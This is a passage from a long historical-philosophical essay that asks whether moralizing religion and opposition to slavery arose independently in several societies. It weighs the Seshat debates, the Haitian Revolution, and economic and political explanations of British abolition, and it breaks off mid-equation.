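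A member of the Seshat team replied in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* that the critics had mishandled gods who spread by conquest or diffusion. If an empire brought its gods to a region, dating their arrival a century earlier puts them there before the conquerors. This objection is good for part of the sample, since moralizing gods first appeared through conquest or missionary work in six of the twelve regions in the main comparison. But it cannot justify treating the unknown cases as absences. In July 2021 Nature published the criticism as *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021), and Whitehouse and colleagues retracted their paper. Retraction Watch (2021) reported that the Whitehouse team's own reanalysis had weakened its conclusions.

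The Seshat team then recoded the data and asked a broader question. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*, replaced the single yes-or-no variable with ten, covering such matters as whether punishment fell on the guilty person or the whole community. They then tested which conditions in one century predicted changes in the next. In simplified form, the model is

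$$M_{t+1} = a + bM_t + cC_t + dW_t + \text{error},$$

where $M$ is the strength of moralizing religion, $C$ is social complexity, $W$ is the intensity of warfare and $t$ is the century. If complexity helps to produce moralizing religion, $c$ should be above zero even after the model allows for warfare and for how moralizing the religion already was. A similar equation with complexity on the left tests the Big Gods hypothesis.

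They found no direct effect in either direction. Warfare and productive agriculture seemed to drive both complexity and moralizing religion. On this account, states under constant threat of attack needed their people to cooperate, and those that developed unifying beliefs were more likely to survive. Mounted warfare was especially important, and it reached the regions bordering the Eurasian steppe first.

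Critics led by Benjamin Purzycki argued that the new data had much the same fault as the old, with "inferred absent" replacing "unknown". In *Big Gods and big science* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues replied that specialists had justified the inferences one by one in more than 200 pages of notes. Turchin's team had also coded some moral punishment as present in early societies with little or no writing, including Hawaii before European contact. This is a real improvement, but some of the inferences are still bold. For the area around Paris, the team inferred that morality was not religion's main concern at any time from 3200 to 27 BCE, because it was not the main concern of any known polytheistic religion in pre-Christian Europe. Purzycki's group also argued from simulations that the statistical method cannot identify causes, which Turchin and colleagues deny. Turchin has since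 published a book on the rise of large states, *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025), but historians still lack the early evidence that would settle the order of events.

The mechanism proposed by the Big Gods hypothesis, that fear of supernatural punishment makes people cooperate, is also uncertain. Turchin and colleagues point out that religious people often describe themselves as more helpful, but studies of their behavior have had mixed results. In some experiments, reminders of secular moral rules worked as well as religious reminders.

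### Contact between the regions

Jaspers's claim that the regions did not know one another is least convincing in the west. In the sixth century BCE the Babylonians deported many Judeans to Babylon. Halton notes that the exiles encountered Babylonian learning there, along with debates about whether the god Marduk was supreme. The Persian king Cyrus then conquered Babylon and let them return. A passage in Isaiah calls Cyrus God's anointed, so at least one of Jaspers's prophets was following Persia closely. Ancient writers claimed that Pythagoras had studied in Egypt and Babylon. Their accounts are late, and he could have learned geometry there without learning any ethics, but Greek astronomy certainly drew heavily on Babylonian astronomy.

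India was less closely connected. Persia ruled part of the Indus valley, but the Buddha taught far to the east, on the plain of the Ganges. The clearest signs of contact come after the Buddha's death, when Ashoka was trying to spread an ethic that already existed. He had inscriptions carved in Greek and Aramaic at Kandahar, in what is now Afghanistan, and claimed in another inscription that his moral teaching had reached five Greek kings.

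China is the strongest candidate for an independent moral advance. In the comments on Turchin's post, Atran argued that fully universal religions developed only after the Silk Road linked a chain of large empires from the Mediterranean to China. Turchin replied that the Silk Road came after the Axial Age and so could not have caused it. Both can be right, since Atran describes how religions matured and spread, and Turchin describes when their founding ideas appeared. The Silk Road made Chinese Buddhism possible, but Confucius and Mozi lived centuries before it opened.

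The connected societies of the Near East and the Mediterranean, including Palestine, Iran and Greece, can therefore count as only one independent discoverer. Egypt belongs to the same group, and its moral ideas are old enough to have influenced the others. China can count as a second independent discoverer, and India probably as a third.

The regions may also have shared a cause without sharing ideas. If mounted warfare spread from the steppe, it put rulers in China, Iran and India under similar pressure within a few centuries, although their philosophers did not know of one another. The spread of a military technique would then explain the roughly similar dates, and the moral responses could still be independent.

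### Which explanation fits

The historical record suggests that different societies invented moralizing religion independently because they shared certain conditions, and that it became as widespread as it is now through diffusion. Turchin and colleagues judge that moral conduct between people was a primary concern of religion in Egypt by the third millennium BCE, and also among the Chuuk of Micronesia, though nobody supposes that either learned it from the other. Since then, a handful of religions have replaced thousands of local ones through missionaries, trade and conquest.

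*Seshat History of the Axial Age* offers a plausible account of the shared condition. Ordinary moral feelings and watchful neighbours can keep most people honest in a small community, but in a large one people can cheat strangers unseen, and rulers can exploit their subjects on a new scale. Both problems create a demand for a higher authority that everyone must answer to.

The Americas are a useful test because they had cities and empires but no contact with Eurasia. Of the seven indigenous American religions in Seshat's sample, specialists judged moral punishment minimal or absent in five and disagreed about the other two. If large societies always needed moralizing gods, the Aztecs and Incas should have had them. The result fits the theory of mounted warfare better, since the Americas had no horses when those empires arose. But the Americas also lacked iron tools and Eurasia's trade routes,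 and much of what scholars know about these religions comes from the Spanish who suppressed them.

Truth-tracking is a poor explanation of moralizing religion. The religions agree that wrongdoers will suffer, but they disagree about whether the suffering comes from a personal god, the law of karma or an impersonal Heaven, and these accounts cannot all be correct. A realist can set the theology aside and say that people recognized that theft and murder are wrong, then invented different explanations of how wrongdoers are punished. But the rules against theft and murder are much older than the Axial Age, and any community needs such rules.

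Contingency mattered most in determining which doctrines became institutions. Buddhism gained the support of Ashoka's empire, while Mohism lost out to its Confucian rivals. Under different rulers, Mozi's impartial concern might have spread more widely and the Buddha's less so.

The case for truth-tracking is stronger for the few teachers who extended moral concern to outsiders. The warfare theory explains why a threatened state would want its own people to trust one another, but not why Mozi, living among warring states, condemned attacks on any of them, or why the Buddha asked for goodwill towards enemies as well as friends. Each man may have seen that the usual reasons for caring about people also apply to outsiders, or he may have been reacting to the misery of the wars around him, in which case a shared condition would again be the explanation. Two cases are too few to decide between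 these explanations, particularly when we do not know how many other thinkers considered the same question and limited their concern to their own people.

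## Whether opposition to slavery arose more than once

Neither Mozi nor the Buddha called for an end to slavery. The Buddha told his lay followers not to trade in human beings, but he didn't tell them to free their slaves, and Buddhist monasteries later owned slaves. Most large societies kept slaves for the next two thousand years. In 1787 a small group in London began a campaign against the British slave trade, and within two centuries nearly every state had outlawed slavery. If moral advances are discovered independently, we would expect other people to have opposed slavery without learning to from the British.

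### The argument from rarity

The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose book *Moral Capital* (2006) explains how British abolitionism began, thinks slavery might well have survived. The philosopher William MacAskill drew on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The simplest version of their argument is in a podcast summary by 80,000 Hours, an organization that interviewed both men:

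1. Slavery was nearly universal, and for most of recorded history people treated it as normal.
2. If abolition had been inevitable, several societies would have produced independent movements against slavery, so that others could have succeeded if one failed.
3. Only one lasting movement arose, the British one.
4. Abolition was therefore contingent.

Brown himself is more cautious. He told 80,000 Hours that the question "can't be proved or disproved", because nobody knows what the nineteenth century would have been like without the campaigns. In that interview he called the changes very unlikely. But in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, he says he is not claiming that abolition was unlikely or highly contingent, only that it was not a natural part of modernization. Brown once wrote that the British movement was a historical accident, but MacAskill's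 endnotes report that Brown has withdrawn the word "accident" because abolition had many causes.

MacAskill imagines rerunning history and asks how often at least 1% of the world's people would still be enslaved once technology reached today's level. He thinks it more likely than not that this would happen in 10% to 90% of reruns. That range is so wide that it excludes little except near certainty either way.

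Brown and MacAskill also mean different things by contingency. Wyman-McCarthy explains in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that Brown emphasizes the unusual moment after the American Revolution, while MacAskill emphasizes the choices of activists. If Brown is right, other activists might have succeeded at that moment, and those who did succeed might have failed thirty years earlier.

The first premise is safest as a claim about large agricultural states. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill ignores the many cultures that did without slavery. David Graeber and David Wengrow argue in *The Dawn of Everything* that some of these cultures, the peoples of northern California, knew of slave-raiding societies farther up the Pacific coast and deliberately rejected slavery. If so, these peoples had an antislavery principle of their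 own. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from customs and stories that outsiders recorded much later. A society can also lack slaves because it has little use for them.

### Objections in principle

Brown suggests that wherever people defended slavery, somebody must have questioned it. This was true in Greece. In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BCE, Aristotle defends slavery against unnamed critics who said that it existed only by convention, depended on force and was therefore unjust. His contemporary Alcidamas declared that nature had made nobody a slave, but he was defending the freedom of the Messenians, a Greek people, and may not have meant this to apply to everyone.

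The fullest surviving ancient attack on slaveholding is a sermon from about 380 CE by Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now central Turkey. He was commenting on a verse of Ecclesiastes in which the speaker boasts of buying slaves. Gregory argued that God had made human beings free and given them authority over animals, but not over one another. He said that no price could be high enough for a person, because a person bears the image of God. He added that master and slave feel the same pain and pleasure, breathe the same air and turn to the same dust.

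That is an objection to slavery itself, although scholars disagree about whether Gregory wanted to abolish it. He criticized the pride of owners and proposed no law. His conclusion was not obvious to other Christians. His brother Basil, also a bishop, read the same scriptures and thought that some people were better off with a master.

Yu Hyŏngwŏn, a Korean Confucian scholar who died in 1673, made a similar argument from a different tradition. Korea had a very large population of hereditary slaves. Yu objected that people are all of the same kind, and asked how one person could treat another as property. He wanted to stop children from inheriting slave status and to replace slaves gradually with hired workers. He otherwise accepted a ranked society, and there is no sign that he knew of any European objection to slavery.

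Gregory and Yu are a good candidate for a moral multiple, though neither started a movement. Both left written arguments that common humanity is incompatible with ownership, and we know of no way either could have learned from the other. Both were also objecting to a familiar local institution, so the match is more definite than most parallels between ancient versions of the Golden Rule.

### Rulers who restricted slavery

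Several Asian rulers acted against slavery long before the British campaign. The Chinese official Wang Mang seized the throne in 9 CE and banned the sale of slaves. In his endnotes, MacAskill dates the ban to 17 CE and explains it as an attempt to limit the power of landowning families. That date is wrong, since Wang Mang withdrew the ban in 12 CE and in 17 CE taxed owners for each slave.

The political motive is plausible, but Wang Mang also gave a moral reason. In his edict he complained that dealers penned slaves like cattle and horses, and he cited a Confucian maxim that human beings are the noblest of creatures. Emperor Guangwu, who restored the Han dynasty soon afterwards, freed several groups of slaves and cited the same maxim when he ruled that a master who killed a slave should not get a lighter sentence. But Wang Mang's own government enslaved many people for breaking its currency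 laws, so he objected to the private slave trade, not to slavery itself.

Later reforms had similar limits. *What We Owe the Future* reports that the Mughal emperor Akbar, who freed slaves in sixteenth-century India, seems to have worried that slave exports were reducing the population, that enslaved peasants paid no tax, and that army officers were turning slaves into private followers. China's Yongzheng Emperor reduced several kinds of unfreedom between 1723 and 1730, apparently because he wanted all his subjects under his direct rule instead of the nobility's. In 1801 the Korean court freed about 66,000 government slaves, after so many had run away that the rest brought in little revenue.

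Rulers in China, India and Korea seem to have adopted these policies independently. Shared conditions explain them well, since any monarch who competes with nobles for taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to limit private slavery. If that explanation is right, we would expect slavery to return when rulers' interests changed, as it did in China. By about 1626 the Manchus, who founded the Qing dynasty, had registered more than two million slaves in the north-eastern province of Liaodong, a region that probably had fewer than six million commoners. China did not outlaw slavery for good until about 1910.

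### Campaigns for particular peoples

Before the eighteenth century, Brown says, opponents of slavery usually challenged the enslavement of particular people in particular places. The Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas is the best-known example. After seeing colonists kill and enslave the peoples of the Americas, he first proposed that the colonists use enslaved Africans instead, believing they were convicts or captives from just wars. He regretted this when he learned how traders really obtained them, but he still accepted in principle that captors could enslave prisoners taken in a just war. Spain's New Laws of 1542 banned the enslavement of Indigenous people, though colonists often evaded the ban.

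In 1776 Muslim clerics took power in Futa Toro, a state on the Senegal River. They forbade the sale of Muslims to European slavers, and their forces later stopped a slave convoy and freed the captives. This organized movement, which changed the law, began eleven years before the London campaign. Brown emphasizes that Islamic revivals in this region aimed to protect fellow Muslims and did not treat slavery itself as wrong.

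Many societies have had a rule against enslaving their own members but not outsiders. Leviticus told Israelites not to treat one another as slaves but allowed them to buy foreigners. Plato wanted Greeks to stop enslaving Greeks. Medieval Christians and Muslims each came to reserve slavery for people of another faith. Some of these traditions influenced one another, but the rule is common enough that it probably had several origins. It follows easily from loyalty to one's own group, and a society can keep it for a thousand years without extending it to outsiders.

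Historians disagree about whether Lourenço da Silva Mendonça went further. He was a prince of Pungo-Andongo, in present-day Angola, whom the Portuguese exiled to Brazil after destroying his kingdom in 1671. He later studied in Portugal and represented Black Catholic brotherhoods in Spain. Nafafé, in *Lourenço da Silva Mendonça and the Black Atlantic Abolitionist Movement*, says that Mendonça arrived in Rome in 1684 to bring a criminal case against the nations involved in Atlantic slavery, including the Vatican. According to Nafafé, he demanded freedom for all enslaved people, as well as for Indigenous Americans and New Christians, who were Jewish converts to Christianity.

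Hawthorne, in *African Intellectuals and Abolitionists*, accepts most of this and thinks histories of abolition should begin with such people instead of with Granville Sharp and William Wilberforce. The historian João Pedro Marques (2022) disagrees in a review of Nafafé's book. He points out that people at the time called the case a petition. Nafafé believes it had even more international support than the later antislavery movements, and Marques asks why, if so, it attracted no public attention and left no successors. Nafafé also thinks the case led to a Portuguese law of 1684 on the transport and treatment of enslaved Africans, but no document confirms this.

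Marques is convincing about the size of the movement, but his argument is weaker evidence of what Mendonça wanted, since Mendonça could have demanded abolition and been ignored. Marques also notes that the king of Portugal didn't recognize the petition as a demand for abolition, which is a better reason to doubt that Mendonça wanted it. In 1686 the Holy Office in Rome condemned the enslavement of innocent people by force or fraud, in reply to similar complaints from Capuchin missionaries, but nobody enforced the ruling. Mendonça probably counts as an independent source of the idea of abolition, and his brotherhoods as the start of a short-lived campaign.

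The British movement grew out of early Quaker protests, so the two count as one case. George Fox, who founded the Quakers, suggested in 1676 that masters free their slaves after some years of faithful service. In 1688 a group in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery itself and appealed to the Golden Rule. Quaker meetings set the protest aside, and almost a century passed before Quakers began expelling members who owned slaves.

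| Case | Date | What they opposed | Level reached | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's unnamed critics | 4th century BCE | Slavery as such, at least when based on force | Idea | No known outside source |
| Wang Mang | 9 to 12 CE | Private trade in slaves | Law, soon withdrawn | No known contact with other cases |
| Gregory of Nyssa | About 380 CE | Slaveholding as such | Idea | Used Jewish and Christian scripture; may have known Greek criticisms |
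| Las Casas | 16th century | Enslavement of Indigenous Americans, later also of Africans seized unjustly | Advocacy and partial law | Catholic and Roman legal tradition |
| Yu Hyŏngwŏn | Mid-17th century | Ownership of people, especially hereditary slavery | Idea | No known contact with European critics |
| Mendonça | 1684 to 1686 | Atlantic slavery, perhaps all slavery | Petition with some organized support | Catholic tradition; a century before the London campaign |
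| Germantown protest | 1688 | Slavery as such | Idea | An early part of the British and American movement |
| Futa Toro | From 1776 | Sale of Muslims | Movement and law | Islamic tradition; began before the London campaign |
| Haiti | From 1791 | At first the rebels' own enslavement, later slavery as such | Movement and lasting law | Some French influence; fought against British troops |

### What enslaved people thought

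Brown says that rebellions by enslaved people are rightly seen as antislavery, but he mostly uses the word for the efforts of people who were neither slaves nor slaveholders. MacAskill follows him and quotes his remark that the causes of slave resistance are not "particularly mysterious". Both men were puzzled that people who profited from slavery turned against it. Slaveholders were puzzled too, and Stephen Fuller, the London agent for Jamaica's planters, was amazed that tens of thousands of people were petitioning Parliament about something that did them no harm.

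Schliesser objects that MacAskill doesn't mention Toussaint Louverture or Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who led the Haitian Revolution. The omission is reasonable in a study of why outsiders joined the abolitionist cause. But it would be strange to leave out the people who knew most about slavery when counting how many independently judged it to be wrong.

If we include enslaved people, independent objections were very common. Nafafé counts 392 revolts aboard slave ships. Marques replies that revolts occurred on only 0.8% of about 47,000 voyages. That percentage mainly reflects how hard it was to revolt in chains against armed sailors. Most of the 392 groups can't have learned to object to slavery from one another. On land, people ran away, killed their captors and founded free settlements in the backcountry. Brown finds it extraordinary that anyone rebelled, given punishments such as cutting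 off an arm.

Many of these people may have objected only to their own enslavement. We can get some idea from what they did once they were free. Brown describes a group of slave-trading princes from what is now Nigeria whom other traders captured and shipped to the Americas. They eventually got home by way of England and went back to trading slaves. The leader of the Zanj rebellion, a large uprising that began in southern Iraq in 869, promised his followers slaves of their own. In Jamaica, communities of escaped slaves signed treaties in 1739 that required them to return later runaways.

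Other people did generalize from their own case. Ottobah Cugoano, who was kidnapped as a boy in present-day Ghana, published a book in London in 1787 demanding an end to slavery itself, while the new London committee was asking only for an end to the slave trade. Brown's account of race suggests why opposition to all slavery became more common in the Americas. A freed slave in the ancient Mediterranean could hope to join slaveholding society, but in the Americas, skin color marked even free Black people as possible slaves, so they could not be secure while slavery lasted.

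A victim's objection is weak evidence that slavery is wrong, judged by the likelihood ratio, because almost anyone would resist enslavement whether or not it was wrong. But slaveholders would also have approved of slavery whether or not it was right. If we discount the victims' judgement as self-interested, we can't treat the owners' long acceptance of slavery as the considered opinion of mankind. The victims also knew more about what slavery was like.

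### The Haitian Revolution

The most important case outside the British movement is Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti. It was the richest slave colony in the Americas when its enslaved people revolted in August 1791. Their first leaders did not demand freedom for all slaves. In negotiations that winter, they offered to send most of the rebels back to the plantations in return for freedom for a few hundred people and better conditions for the rest.

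The demand grew as the war continued, and by August 1793 Toussaint was calling for liberty and equality throughout the colony. That month a French commissioner, who needed the rebels' help against Spain and Britain, proclaimed freedom in the north. The government in Paris extended emancipation to all French colonies in 1794, although several never carried it out. Napoleon reversed this policy in 1802 and sent an army to Saint-Domingue. The former slaves and their allies defeated it, declared independence in 1804 and abolished slavery forever in their constitution of 1805.

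Haiti seems to be a clear exception to Brown's claim in the Asterisk interview that no country abolished slavery "independent of the example or the force of the British Empire". In 1793 Britain had not abolished even its slave trade, and the troops it sent to Saint-Domingue maintained slavery in the areas they occupied. Haitians therefore ended slavery without a British example and against British force.

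The rebels' ideas were less independent of outside influence than their victory was. They knew about the French Revolution and its declaration of rights, and some had heard of abolitionists in Paris, whose society was an offshoot of the one in London. But most of the rebels had been born in Africa, and they didn't need French ideas to want to be free. French politics seems to have mattered more in turning a revolt into a fight for a general principle and giving the rebels a chance to win.

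Toussaint had used soldiers to keep workers on the plantations, and Haitian rulers tried similar measures after independence. These measures seriously restricted the workers' freedom, but nobody could legally own or sell them. By 1816 at the latest, a Haitian government was opposing slavery outside its own borders. That year President Alexandre Pétion gave Simón Bolívar ships and weapons for his war against Spain, on condition that he free the slaves in the lands he liberated.

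Haiti shows that the third premise depends heavily on how "movement" is defined. If a movement must consist of people who are not themselves enslaved, the British movement may be the only lasting one. If it can include anyone who organizes to end slavery, movements arose in Britain and Haiti within six years of each other.

### How much one movement can prove

The existence of only one abolitionist movement would not prove that abolition was contingent, because a successful movement could have forestalled others, as Merton thought happens with discoveries. Reformers elsewhere would naturally copy the British campaign once it was famous. After the British navy began stopping slave ships and British diplomats began pressing other governments to sign treaties, nobody could find out whether those countries would have acted on their own initiative.

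Suppose that by 1787 conditions were so favorable that another society would have started its own movement after an average wait of fifty years. The chance of a second movement within 150 years would then be 95%. But if British influence reached other societies after only twenty years, there would be a 67% chance that none of them had started a movement by then. With an average wait of a thousand years, that chance would be 98%. Seeing no second movement would therefore favor the longer wait by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. These numbers are invented, but the result is similar for any short interval between the first success and its spread. If Haiti counts as a second movement, even this slight evidence disappears.

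The earlier centuries are better evidence. If a new movement had been likely every fifty years since antiquity, there would have been dozens before 1787. Anyone who thinks abolition was inevitable must therefore explain what changed in the eighteenth century to make it so. Ogburn would have expected such a change, like the one that came before the calculus. But the long delay counts against a simple form of truth-tracking, for the reason Sauer gave.

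The forestalling reply also needs evidence that others were already moving toward the same conclusion. Brown himself provides some. He told 80,000 Hours that without the Quakers, evangelical missionaries angry at planters who kept the gospel from enslaved people might have opened another route to abolition. He thinks Massachusetts might have outlawed slavery even without the American Revolution, and that Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, if its leading organizer, Thomas Clarkson, had died as a child. Vermont banned adult slavery in its 1777 constitution, and Pennsylvania passed a gradual emancipation law in 1780, both before the London campaign began. These people belonged to the same English-speaking world, so they were not independent discoverers, but the evidence makes the outcome look less dependent on a few individuals in London.

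Slavery showed few signs of ending in the largest slave economies. Jacobin's *Slavery, Capitalism, and the Politics of Abolition* (2024) describes the historian Robin Blackburn's account of a "Second Slavery", which grew after the Haitian Revolution to produce cotton in the United States, coffee in Brazil and sugar in Cuba. Blackburn considers it more durable and productive than the older kind. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. Without outside pressure, these societies might have kept slavery for a long time, even if reformers elsewhere had succeeded.

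It is also hard to say what counts as one movement. Wyman-McCarthy reports that historians increasingly describe overlapping movements, in which Black and White activists argued in different ways for different ends. But overlapping movements that share pamphlets and organizers are not independent trials, so we still have something close to a sample of one for estimating how likely abolition was.

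### Idea, movement and institution

The idea that slavery is wrong in itself had more than one origin. Gregory and Yu are the strongest pair of independent cases. Aristotle's critics may be a third, although Gregory had a Greek education and could have known of such arguments. We can't say how many enslaved people reached the same conclusion, because so few had a chance to write it down. Those who agreed may have recognized the same moral truth, or they may have agreed because of shared psychology, since masters everywhere had to treat as property people who plainly thought and suffered as they did.

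As far as historians know, a sustained movement to end slavery everywhere, led by people who were not enslaved, arose only once. Brown mainly argues that people can disapprove of something and still be far from acting against it, and the earlier cases support him. Gregory persuaded few owners, Yu's proposals were never carried out, and Mendonça got no further than a hearing in Rome. No one knows whether a second movement would eventually have appeared.

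Rulers independently restricted slavery many times, but their measures usually protected a favored group or the ruler's own revenue, and often lapsed. The lasting abolition of slavery altogether has two origins that are at least partly independent, one in Haiti and one in the English-speaking world. Most countries that abolished slavery later did so after the British had begun to press for it, so their laws provide little evidence of further independent origins.

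## Why organized abolition succeeded and how it spread

The campaign that began in London in 1787 changed the law, which Gregory of Nyssa and Yu Hyŏngwŏn never did. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. The act first required former slaves to work for their old owners as "apprentices", and they became fully free only in 1838. By then Britain had spent more than twenty years pressing other governments to give up the slave trade.

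Historians disagree about why the campaign succeeded, and their answers bear on whether other societies would have organized against slavery without Britain. That is more likely if the cause was large markets and wage labor, which many countries eventually developed, than if it was the loss of the American colonies, which was specific to Britain.

### Whether slavery had stopped paying

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery once it had become a burden. As the historian David Brion Davis summarized the argument in *The New York Review of Books* in 1988, profits from slavery had helped to finance British industry. But after American independence, Caribbean planters faced exhausted soil and heavy debts, and they grew more sugar than their protected market in Britain could absorb. Manufacturers who wanted freer trade turned against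 them. Williams admired the abolitionists' skill as propagandists, but he thought overproduction had forced Parliament to abolish the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

Seymour Drescher attacked this account in *Econocide* (1977), using the kind of trade statistics that Williams had relied on. He argued that Britain abolished the slave trade when its slave system was at the height of its potential. The value of West Indian trade had risen sharply since the early 1780s, and its share of all British overseas trade began its long decline only well after 1807. The historian David Eltis went further, arguing that slavery in the Americas was most valuable after 1807, because demand for sugar, coffee and cotton was soaring. The ban kept British planters from taking full advantage of this demand. With no new captives arriving, the enslaved population fell by 10.8% in Jamaica and 25.3% in the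 newer sugar colonies by 1834, while planters in Cuba and Brazil went on importing Africans.

Davis thought Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's theory, but he complained that nobody had explained why so many people at the time believed the colonies were in decline. *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2003) offers an answer. Sugar prices and estimated slave prices from the Jamaica Archives point to overproduction and a financial crisis among planters just before 1807. Both sides could be right, since planters who ship more sugar at lower prices can have growing trade and shrinking profits. A glut may have made it easier for Parliament to stop the import of new slaves, but it was not a sign that slavery was dying. Martins (2026), in *Capital and Coercion*, reports that households in the Cape Colony, in present-day South Africa, kept accumulating slaves for decades after 1807, apparently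 because slaves were valuable as capital assets.

The cost of abolition is also evidence against Williams's theory, because a government that cared only about revenue is unlikely to have kept up such an expensive policy for sixty years. Parliament paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 5% of national income. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) cites an estimate by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape that the total cost of Britain's antislavery policy, including naval patrols, lost trade and higher sugar prices, was about 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

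A weaker version of the theory survives these objections. As industry grew, most British people got a smaller share of their income from slavery, so fewer had a reason to defend it. That would explain why the planters had too few allies, but not why anyone campaigned against them.

### Markets and wage labor

Thomas Haskell, another historian, began from the fact that we know strangers are starving but seldom feel to blame. In two articles published in 1985, he argued that people feel responsible for distant suffering only when they have some familiar way of affecting it, and that long-distance trade gave them one. As Boston Review's *Learning Sympathy* explains, successful traders have to keep promises to strangers and see a bargain from the other side, and they come to expect that they can make things happen far away. A merchant who runs a business in Jamaica by letter finds it harder to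 think of suffering there as out of reach. *Philosophers, Historians, and Suffering Strangers* finds the same idea in Peter Singer's work on famine, where what we are responsible for depends partly on the available means of helping.

Haskell was arguing against Davis, who had proposed in 1975 that antislavery served the interests of industrial employers. Davis argued that by condemning slavery, employers made wage labor look free, however harsh their factories were. According to Pinkard (2014), in *Adam Rothman's Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar*, Haskell objected that Davis had to attribute self-deception to people who sincerely professed a love of liberty, and that class interest did not explain why a movement arose so suddenly after people had accepted slavery for some 3,000 years.

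Davis replied in 1987, and *The Antislavery Debate* (Bender, Ashworth and colleagues, 1992) collected the exchange. In a 1988 essay, Davis still connected abolition with economic interest but denied that this made the reformers' morality a sham. He suggested that employers and workers understood "free labor" in conflicting ways but could unite behind it against slavery in distant colonies. British leaders joined them only when they believed that free labor would be less dangerous than slavery and better for the imperial economy.

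Haskell's theory is hard to reconcile with the behavior of the people most experienced in long-distance trade. The historian Adam Rothman, whose seminar Pinkard describes, pointed out that the slave trade fit easily into the new markets. European slavers dealt courteously with their African suppliers and seemed blind to the suffering of the people they bought. The Dutch had traded overseas on a large scale since the early seventeenth century, yet they never had a mass antislavery movement, and they kept slaves in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. Haskell can reply that markets only made abolition possible, but then something else must explain why a mass movement arose in Britain and not in the Netherlands.

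The philosopher Nigel Pleasants argued in 2010 that people had long been able to see what was wrong with slavery but could not imagine doing without it. On this view, moral criticism became effective when a large wage-based economy showed there was a workable alternative. Earlier British attitudes to labor fit this account well. George Berkeley, who held in 1712 that we ought to promote the happiness of all mankind, also recommended enslaving beggars to make them work. Eltis thinks such proposals went out of favor when employers noticed that people would work harder for wages if there were attractive goods to buy. Slaves grew many of these goods, such as sugar, coffee and tobacco.

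Events after emancipation pose a problem for Pleasants. Free people in the sugar colonies would not accept the old plantation discipline, and Britain brought in indentured workers from India to save the plantations of Jamaica, Trinidad and Guiana from ruin. Wage labor was not a good substitute for slavery in these colonies, so Pleasants needs the weaker claim that people in Britain believed it would be. Adam Smith had encouraged that belief by arguing that someone who can't own property has no interest except to eat as much and work as little as possible.

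### Moral capital

Christopher Brown's explanation is political. During the quarrel that led to the American Revolution, colonists blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American planters for slavery. Until then, Brown says, there had been "a certain kind of conspiracy of silence", because slavery benefited everyone in the empire except the slaves. Slavery became a political issue once each side had used it to embarrass the other. Britain then lost the war, and opposing the slave trade became a way to show that the empire still deserved respect. Brown calls this earned reputation "moral capital".

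Individuals also had something to gain. Quakers wanted to keep their religious community pure, and Thomas Clarkson, then in his twenties, hoped to make his name. Brown can think of only one abolitionist, the Philadelphia Quaker Anthony Benezet, who had no other purpose that mattered to him as much. Brown thinks people rarely act on a moral belief until it becomes connected with other things they care about, so he doesn't conclude that the others were insincere.

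This explains the date better than the economic theories do, because the movement began four years after the peace treaty, while the slave trade was flourishing. It explains less well why abolition remained popular for the next fifty years, long after the embarrassment of 1783 had faded. It is also hard to test with one case. France lost most of its North American empire in 1763 without turning against slavery, although Brown could answer that the French had not been arguing with their colonists about liberty.

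### Interests and values in the British campaign

Figueroa and Fouka tested whether industrialization increased support for abolition, using 12,124 petitions that reached Parliament in the main campaign years between 1788 and 1833. They assigned each petition to one of 9,134 parishes in England and Wales. Because no yearly record of local industry exists, they used the share of each parish that lay over coal, combined with the growth of national coal consumption. As a second substitute, they used the number of water mills in the fifteenth century, combined with the growth of national industrial output. They compared changes within each parish to remove the effects of parish characteristics that stayed the same.

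Petitioning grew by about 19% more in parishes entirely over coal than in parishes without coal, and by 21% more in parishes with ten medieval mills than in those with none. Figueroa and Fouka added one to every petition count before taking logarithms, because zero has no logarithm. For a parish that would otherwise have sent no petitions, a 19% increase therefore means about one extra petition every five campaign years. The estimated effect of coal shrank by a third when they controlled for geography. When they used river flow and the slope of the land to predict where mills would be, the estimated effect of mills became about twenty times larger. Because the estimates vary so much, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

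Individual records also link manufacturing to support for abolition. Figueroa and Fouka could identify the occupations of 281 people who signed a surviving antislavery petition from Manchester, dated 1806. About 7.8% of the city's manufacturers had signed, compared with 0.5% of its textile workers. Among 3,463 prominent men of the period, a link to manufacturing predicted membership of the 1787 abolition society better than any other trait except being a Quaker.

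They also studied how members of Parliament voted in 1833 on how long the apprenticeship should last and how much compensation slaveholders should receive. To measure the members' values, they counted words about harm and fairness in their speeches and subtracted words about loyalty and authority.

| Members of Parliament | Share linked to slave ownership | Moral language | Difference in chance of an antislavery vote, other things equal |
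|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialists | 4% | More about harm and fairness | 27 points higher |
| Nobility | 7% to 8% | More about loyalty and authority | 10 points lower, but uncertain |
| Gentry | 15% | No clear tendency | About the same |
| Merchants | 30% | No clear tendency | About the same |
| Slaveholders | All | No clear tendency | 21 points lower |

If only financial interest had mattered, the nobility should have been among the strongest supporters of abolition, since few of them had money in slavery. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that both values and economic interest mattered. They found no evidence that industrialists voted for abolition to get cheaper sugar or freer trade, and industrialists also used the language of harm and fairness in debates on other subjects.

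The evidence about values is the weakest. Only 25 of the 546 members were industrialists, and the difference in their language was no longer statistically clear when Figueroa and Fouka compared speeches within the same debate. The researchers also took their word list from modern psychology, and they could not tell why industrialists had these values. Many industrialists came from middle-class families outside the established church, so the values may have been older than the factories.

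Their theory of how industry helped is more persuasive because it doesn't require anyone to change their mind. In the model, a group joins the campaign if

$$v > s + \frac{c}{\Delta},$$

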